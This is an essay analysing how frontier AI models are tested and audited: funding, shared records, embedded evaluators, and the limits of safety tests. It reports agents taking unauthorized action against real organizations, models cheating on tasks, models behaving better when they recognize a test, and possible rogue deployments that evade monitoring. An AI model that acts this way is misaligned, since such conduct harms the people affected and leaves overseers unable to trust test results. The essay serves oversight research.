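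A government can pay for tests without taking money from the companies it examines. Zero Energy fits what Thurnherr and colleagues call a government-contractor collaboration, one of four ways they describe to develop a test. In the other three, a government alone, a third party with a grant, or the AI company develops it. AISI still depends on the companies' cooperation, though, because it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. AISI also had an accident during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It has since tightened its security.

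Governments also have their own interests. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was worse at hacking than leading American models. There's no particular reason to doubt the finding, but neither government is neutral about how Chinese and American models compare. Political priorities also shift. Both institutes had "Safety" in their names until 2025, when the British one replaced it with "Security" and the American one dropped it.

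Philanthropy avoids some of these interests, but it can leave a charity heavily dependent on one foundation. On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months for work that includes studying what models can do on their own, assessing risks and investigating incidents. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Other donors pay specifically for computing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists its grants in *Funders*, which records $600,000 for a compute budget in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving gave another $22.7 million in general support in October. Its listed gifts to Epoch since March 2025 come to at least $34.6 million, so Epoch would be in trouble if this donor stopped giving.

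A compulsory levy would split the cost of testing among the companies that create the need for it. Each might pay according to its revenue or computing power, and a separate body would choose the evaluators. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing nonprofit AVERI, has raised the related idea of pooled industry funding, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Under a levy, evaluators would be more independent because no company could punish a critical one by hiring someone else next time. Much of that independence would be lost if the fund were voluntary or the companies chose its board.

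Free credits are the most common help developers give evaluators and the easiest to withdraw. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This distinction makes some sense, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with credits, so losing them would hurt less than losing a large cash contract. But an evaluator that needs millions of tokens for its next test still has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the developer, and the developer may be able to see how the credits are used. Unless they agree otherwise, the developer could learn what is in the test and train its next model to pass.

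Money no longer seems to be the tightest limit for the best-funded evaluators. At rental prices, all of METR's $71 million would buy 40 to 67 jailbreak searches the size of OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, but METR also needs to pay people, who are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. More money would help smaller groups, and it would help all evaluators build new tests. But without a right of access, a richer evaluator would still have to wait its turn on the same capped connection.

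### Whether reruns waste money

Paying for reruns means paying again for results that somebody already has. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer running a set of agent benchmarks, an academic group repeating some of them, an auditor rerunning them on the models it cares about, and a journalist paying again to spot-check the scores. Most publish only a final score, which is no use to the next group because it needs to know the prompts, the scaffold and what happened in each run.

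The EvalEval Coalition created Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public store for full evaluation records. Its software converts records from common testing tools, including AISI's Inspect. A group that finds a complete PaperBench record there could skip the $9,500 baseline and spend its money on an untried variation. Ndzomga's work on shrinking agent tests benefited from records that Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for. NAS-Bench-101, an older precedent, used more than 100 years of processor time to train a large set of small models and published the results as a table. Researchers comparing methods for designing models could then look up an answer that might otherwise have taken them 100 GPU-hours.

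In its article, the coalition argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. That looks too optimistic for agent tests. Using every result twice halves the cost, but by the article's own figures, dropping the easiest and hardest tasks saves at least as much. The two methods can be combined, however, and sharing records doesn't narrow the test.

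Sharing records also can't replace every repeated test, because even a complete record is still the developer's account of its own test. It makes sense to share results that nobody disputes and save the money for rerunning the few tests that decide whether a dangerous model gets released. The results of those tests are also the hardest to share. A full record of the Zero Energy runs, for example, would show in detail how to take over a hardened network, so AISI could safely give it only to other evaluators it had vetted.

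## The case for inspecting the developer's work from inside

Like AISI, developers hold records that they can safely show only to people they have vetted. One answer is to let outside evaluators inspect those records on site. On this view, an outside body doesn't have to match a developer's spending on computing. If it can read the developer's files, question its staff and use its machines, it can find out whether the published account is true and tell the public.

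An inspector could check parts of OpenAI's summary of its jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 without repeating the search, which few outsiders could afford to do. The company might have attacked a stricter version of the safeguards than the one it released, or left out a second jailbreak that still worked. Nothing suggests that it did either, but an inspector could check both by reading the search logs and talking to the engineers who ran the search. If the inspector thought the search had neglected some type of attack, a short experiment on OpenAI's own machines might be enough to find out.

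Inspection can also catch failures that no test of a model would reveal. The gap in Anthropic's biological filters was on the platforms its contractors used, so a tester working through the public product would presumably have found the filters running. An inspector could have found the gap by asking for a list of every place where people used Claude and checking the settings on each.

### Auditing and its levels of assurance

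*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. It divides an auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification is checking whether what a company says about its safety is true. Evaluation, which the paper defines as a separate task, is judging the company's systems and practices against a standard, such as its own policies, the law or industry best practice.

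Suppose a developer reports that its model failed a hacking task in three attempts with one scaffold. An auditor who finds three genuine failures in the logs has verified the claim, but might still criticize the developer for making so few attempts. Outsiders probably save the most money on verification, since the developer has already paid for the runs. Evaluating whether the testing was adequate takes more expertise and sometimes new tests, because an auditor who thinks it was too narrow may have to show what it missed.

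Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. An auditor who looks only at a model can make what they call an abstraction error, a conclusion about the whole drawn from one part. A model might do well in every test and still be dangerous because the company's monitoring doesn't cover the copies its own engineers use. The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would see the inside of the model, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of its decisions. They would also interview staff.

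Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, indicating how much confidence its conclusions deserve. AAL-1 matches the best practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's claims and looks at risk across the organization. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about something important.

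A serious weakness of inspection is that an inspector who reads logs on a company's machines has to trust that nobody removed any, because there is no dependable way to check yet. Inspection can catch carelessness, wishful thinking and selective reporting, but a company determined to fool its inspectors might succeed. If outsiders rerun an evaluation, they at least produce some evidence that the developer didn't supply, although the developer still supplies the model.

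Audits also go out of date. An audit of OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 would have revealed little about Astra two months later. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the assumptions behind it and to lapse once they no longer hold. They also want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a supervisory body for auditors modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms.

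Many of the paper's coauthors work for organizations that would carry out such audits or already do similar work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. They would benefit if companies adopted the proposal. But they also openly describe how developers at the time negotiated a separate contract for each outside assessment. The public rarely saw the terms, and the developer could influence the timing, the scope and what was published.

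### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried out a broader kind of assessment in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a single report on all four after the companies approved which of their private facts it could disclose. The assessment covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, so METR did not tie it to the release of any model.

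The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier contracts, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

But METR let any company leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until that company had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw what METR had found. Companies could also redact or anonymize facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it admits was subjective. It removed a number of interesting details without marking where.

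### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face while its own inquiry was still under way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

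They planned to stay from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. In their first private report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and they returned on August 15 and 16 to work with a fuller set. On this last visit, they also learned that they had mistaken an agent's name in the records for a project phase. METR published its findings on August 26.

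These return visits are a good argument for inspection. The investigators could say what was missing and get more, while someone who receives a file of transcripts has to work with whatever is in it. OpenAI also gave the investigators unusually high usage limits.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, all extremely long, and a separate store of more than 70,000 messages and files. To read every transcript during six days on site, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the credits and usage limits, so those agents probably ran on its models, at least in part. If so, the investigators were relying on one set of OpenAI's models to analyze what another had done, with limited time to check the results.

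METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits, or around $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on experiments. The total is roughly 60 times what AISI's successful runs on Zero Energy cost, and between a quarter and two-fifths of the rental price of OpenAI's jailbreak search. So inspection isn't always the cheaper option. Reading records this long takes more computing than many academic groups could pay for, and here the developer paid. But no rerun could have answered the question, because the investigators wanted to know what had happened in one particular week.

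OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The investigation did not examine earlier incidents in training, the company's own inquiry, or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI published a separate report on the incident, which METR did not see beforehand and did not try to confirm. The investigators produced their own account, and readers had to compare it with OpenAI's. This wasn't verification in the sense that Brundage and colleagues use the term.

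OpenAI could also redact any private information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is still better than having to trust OpenAI.

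### The promise of employee-like access

By September, some evaluators wanted to work inside developers before anything went wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three problems with testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. First, as Hobbhahn warned, a misaligned model can do harm before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on safeguards around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to a warning. Third, the model may recognize that it is being tested, which could change how it behaves. An outsider who arrives a week before release can do little about these problems, however much computing power they have. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught the problem behind the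 Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that month in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

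Evaluators quickly tried to pin down what such promises should mean. On September 18 more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks for at least the following:

- The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
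- Several organizations with different expertise take part, and they can say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect things such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
- The company can't punish an evaluator for unflattering findings, whether by suing it or by leaving it without funds.
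- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how well the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The paper also argues that embedding evaluators can be safer than sending material out. This seems right, given METR's own security lapses. Transcripts that stay on a developer's machines can't leak from an evaluator's server, though a careless or dishonest evaluator could still do harm.

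Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator the same day as the open letter. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. It says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

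On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks. Anthropic says it is doing this because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, since some of it would help attackers or competitors.

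Apollo Research similarly argues that an evaluator can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without revealing the details. Apollo concedes that developers will always understand their own training runs better than an outsider can. But one evaluator can build expertise in detecting deceptive models and use it at several companies, if they give it access.

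The new terms didn't apply to work already in progress. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published five days after the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its feedback.

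### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In September, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for safety assessors, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it might keep the public from learning of other problems until after they had been affected.

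The agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the agreements' terms.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This is close to the design in Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims. Nobody outside OpenAI could afford to repeat its training to see what it rewarded, but an inspector can read the training data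 and the records of what staff changed.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to have METR assess the monitors that watch its models, which METR suggested in a proposal dated October 14. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

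Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one contract. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to many old transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that is purely internal. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

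The table compares the terms of six engagements.

| Engagement in 2026 | What the outsiders can see | Who controls what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Top internal models with raw reasoning, and private facts about their use | METR, but companies could withhold private facts or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, and staff who could answer questions | OpenAI could redact any private information beyond the scope and terms |
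| METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report | The internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee sees | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some facts |
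| Transluce inside OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal models |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage the employees an inspector would most like to meet.

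OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem fair, and even this limited access gives assessors much more than an outsider gets from a system card.

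### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all these arrangements. Six evaluators have desks at Anthropic, but their presence gives the public no information about Anthropic's models until they report what they checked, how they checked it and what they found.

Some of OpenAI's terms make that harder. Transluce can test a model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use. OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a month, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep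 a true statement out of the report by declining to confirm it when Apollo has no other evidence.

Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce can say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the board committee will see what the public can't. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, but a skeptical reader still can't check the conclusion and has to rely on an expert's testimony.

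The value of that testimony depends partly on whether the evaluator could have reached the opposite conclusion. A general statement that an evaluator spent four months inside and was reassured would be weak evidence. It would be much stronger if the evaluator had named a claim in advance, said what would disprove it and then looked where such evidence was likely to be. This is the main attraction of Apollo Research's method. Apollo itself warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

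### Who can end the arrangement

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

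Since Gyges wrote in mid-September, Anthropic has answered some of these concerns by giving up its veto over METR's publications and bringing in other evaluators, so the public doesn't depend only on METR. But adding Accenture does little for independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but will pay Accenture itself. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter forbids payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee would satisfy that rule, but the hope of another contract could still influence an evaluator.

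The point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because their power comes from the law, whereas METR's comes from an agreement with the company it is examining. The best reply is that Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly, so ending it would be embarrassing and people would ask why. In the four-company pilot, by contrast, a participant could leave without outsiders knowing. The public pressure to continue is stronger if evaluators publish on a fixed schedule, as GovAI recommends, because people would then notice a missing report.

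Gyges goes further and says the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems too strong, since Anthropic could have kept its veto and shown METR only finished reports, as it had before. But Gyges is right that the comparison with bank supervisors makes the arrangement look better than it is, and a legislator who took it literally might wrongly conclude that a law was unnecessary. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedding to complement other forms of oversight, not replace them.

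### Credits and the next invitation

Relying on a developer's credits may matter less for work inside the company than for outside tests. OpenAI will cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and provide the devices and workspace. But the evaluator is using the developer's machines to study the developer's models, so the developer could cut off the work even if the evaluator paid. Fixing the budget in advance would help more than changing who pays, because the developer couldn't then shrink it when early findings looked bad.

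The worry about future access is more serious, and METR has been open about it. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR says it knew that a harsh account might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and that this influenced how it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. According to the Frontier Risk Report, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

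Some of this is good practice, since a careful author drops claims they can't defend. But the missing comparisons are a loss. A customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to give an informed opinion. The redactions are harder to judge from outside, because readers don't know which ones METR chose not to contest.

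METR has a reasonable defense for working on these terms. If it had refused, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account of the July incident. Transluce will soon face the same dilemma. Its six weeks at OpenAI end in January, and the two organizations intend to follow them with a broader assessment in early 2027. They haven't finalized the details, so Transluce may well be writing its verdict on OpenAI's tests while negotiating for better access to them. A legal right of access would remove much of the dilemma, because an evaluator wouldn't need to be invited back.

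## The case that no one's tests can yet show a model is safe

A legal right of access would let outside evaluators test models, but it wouldn't improve their tests. Some skeptics therefore think the dispute over who runs and pays for tests is secondary. If a test can't support the conclusion a developer draws from it, an outsider who repeats it at public expense will get the same weak evidence, and an inspector will confirm only that the developer ran the test.

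### What a clean result takes for granted

Most safety claims are claims that a model can't do something. For example, a developer might say that its model can't take over a company's network because it failed a set of hacking challenges. Getting from "the model failed our tests" to "the model can't do this" takes several assumptions, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out.

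The developer first assumes that its testers elicited enough of the model's capabilities. To assess misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than a criminal could. They can do this by further training a version that has no refusal training, while the public gets a monitored version. If the concern is that a model might act on its own, testers have no human adversary to measure against, so they have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart could not see how anyone would show that testers had done so.

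The challenges also have to cover every serious route to harm, so the developer must have thought of them all. Failing a challenge must rule out success at the real attack, which it does only if every way of carrying out the attack needs the skill being tested. A model that can't find flaws in software might still get into a network with a password that someone left in a shared document. Experts can perhaps anticipate what human attackers would try, but a model acting alone might find a route that no human had considered.

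The model must also behave in the test as it would in use. An evaluator who sees only the score can't tell a model that fails on purpose from one that lacks the ability.

Finally, the result has to extend to later models, or the developer needs some warning before the danger arrives. Safety policies often rely on tests for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor, and if enough training separates the two for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart thought no one could rigorously justify either assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about two months later, did so in every completed run. A model's results can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. AISI suggests testing again when a developer adds tools such as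 web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out a model's abilities.

If each of these four assumptions had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was false (1 − 0.9⁴). If any were false, the developer would not have shown that the model was safe, though that alone wouldn't make the model dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. A halt would be very costly, and they say themselves that many of the assumptions can't yet be justified, so the rule might stop most frontier development immediately. The first half of the proposal would cost much less, and a published list would at least let an outsider with a small budget see which assumption to challenge.

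### Evaluation awareness

The assumption that models behave the same in tests as they do after release has become harder to defend since 2024, because models have become better at recognizing tests (evaluation awareness). Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to recognize tests and deceive could look harmless in tests and act differently after release.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 tries to measure how often this recognition matters. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the post *Anthropic should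 measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the card's wording is confusing and that the card says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the other alignment results for the effect of awareness.

An outside test gives some idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a test environment that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat, with and without this line in the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.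 Fable 5.2 behaved well in most of the honeypots but cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its honeypot results may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

An OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long safety tests and in similar situations during real use. Less intuitively, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was true and in the other when it was false. This may fit with the Fable result, because the line in that prompt also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

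A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Finding out which requires comparing the test results with records of real use, which belong to the developer. Even an outsider who pays for a perfect rerun of the test can't measure the difference without those records.

More realistic tests might help, but models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* summarizes work in which AI investigators explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could show its full ability in capability tests and behave well only in alignment tests. There is some evidence that awareness of a test affects behavior. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful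 behavior rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it. The problem also extends beyond American companies. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their American rivals in a few months, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

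Tests of ability have a simpler problem, which is that models pass them. METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model would complete half the time. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a task takes a human *t* hours, the model's chance of success is roughly 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

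To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including many that the model usually fails. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

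The next month, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it scored the model's cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
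| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far outside the suite's reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion was probably right, but an outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own numbers to support a claim that the model lacked an ability.

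METR has since built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Current models still fail some tasks, but people have to judge many of these, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement. Making tasks longer won't help for long either. If time horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, models would catch up with tasks four times as long in eight months.

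Longer tasks may not even be harder by a predictable amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who assumes that every tenfold increase in time horizon is equally hard could badly misjudge how far a model is from a threshold.

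### Cotra's argument for evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in its investigation at OpenAI, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to check, but companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too general to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on those benchmarks.

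Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and looking for different ways to test them. Readers would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could examine the evidence and disagree with the investigator's judgment. Companies could learn about each other's methods in enough detail to try them, which is legally and socially difficult to do in private. Scientists with less to gain from rapid progress could help set standards. The public could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to their hosts.

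This is a good argument against asking an auditor for a general verdict that a company is safe, but it's less persuasive against checking narrower claims now. Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI, announced after Cotra wrote, lists four claims to examine, including that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An investigator could find evidence against that claim in the transcripts. But even if all four claims held up, they wouldn't show that the company's models are safe.

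Publishing the evidence may prove harder than Cotra hoped. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it conflicts with the hope that companies will learn from each other's reports. Readers got METR's judgment without most of the material they would need to disagree with it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists' views would have been especially useful.

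### What imperfect tests can establish

The best reply to the skeptics is that many useful conclusions don't need all these assumptions. GPT-6 Astra took over Zero Energy whether or not it knew it was in a test, and doubts about elicitation don't change that. Presence results can still be misinterpreted, but someone who reads the transcripts or the code can usually find the problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers, which showed impressive ability, though not the kind the benchmark was supposed to measure. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

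Some absence claims hold up too, if they are specific about scope and date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from the four-company pilot that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. But they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The problems with alignment benchmarks do little to weaken this conclusion, because METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. It relied more on real incidents, on how the companies monitored their agents, and on evidence that the models couldn't do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. METR expected the conclusion to weaken within months.

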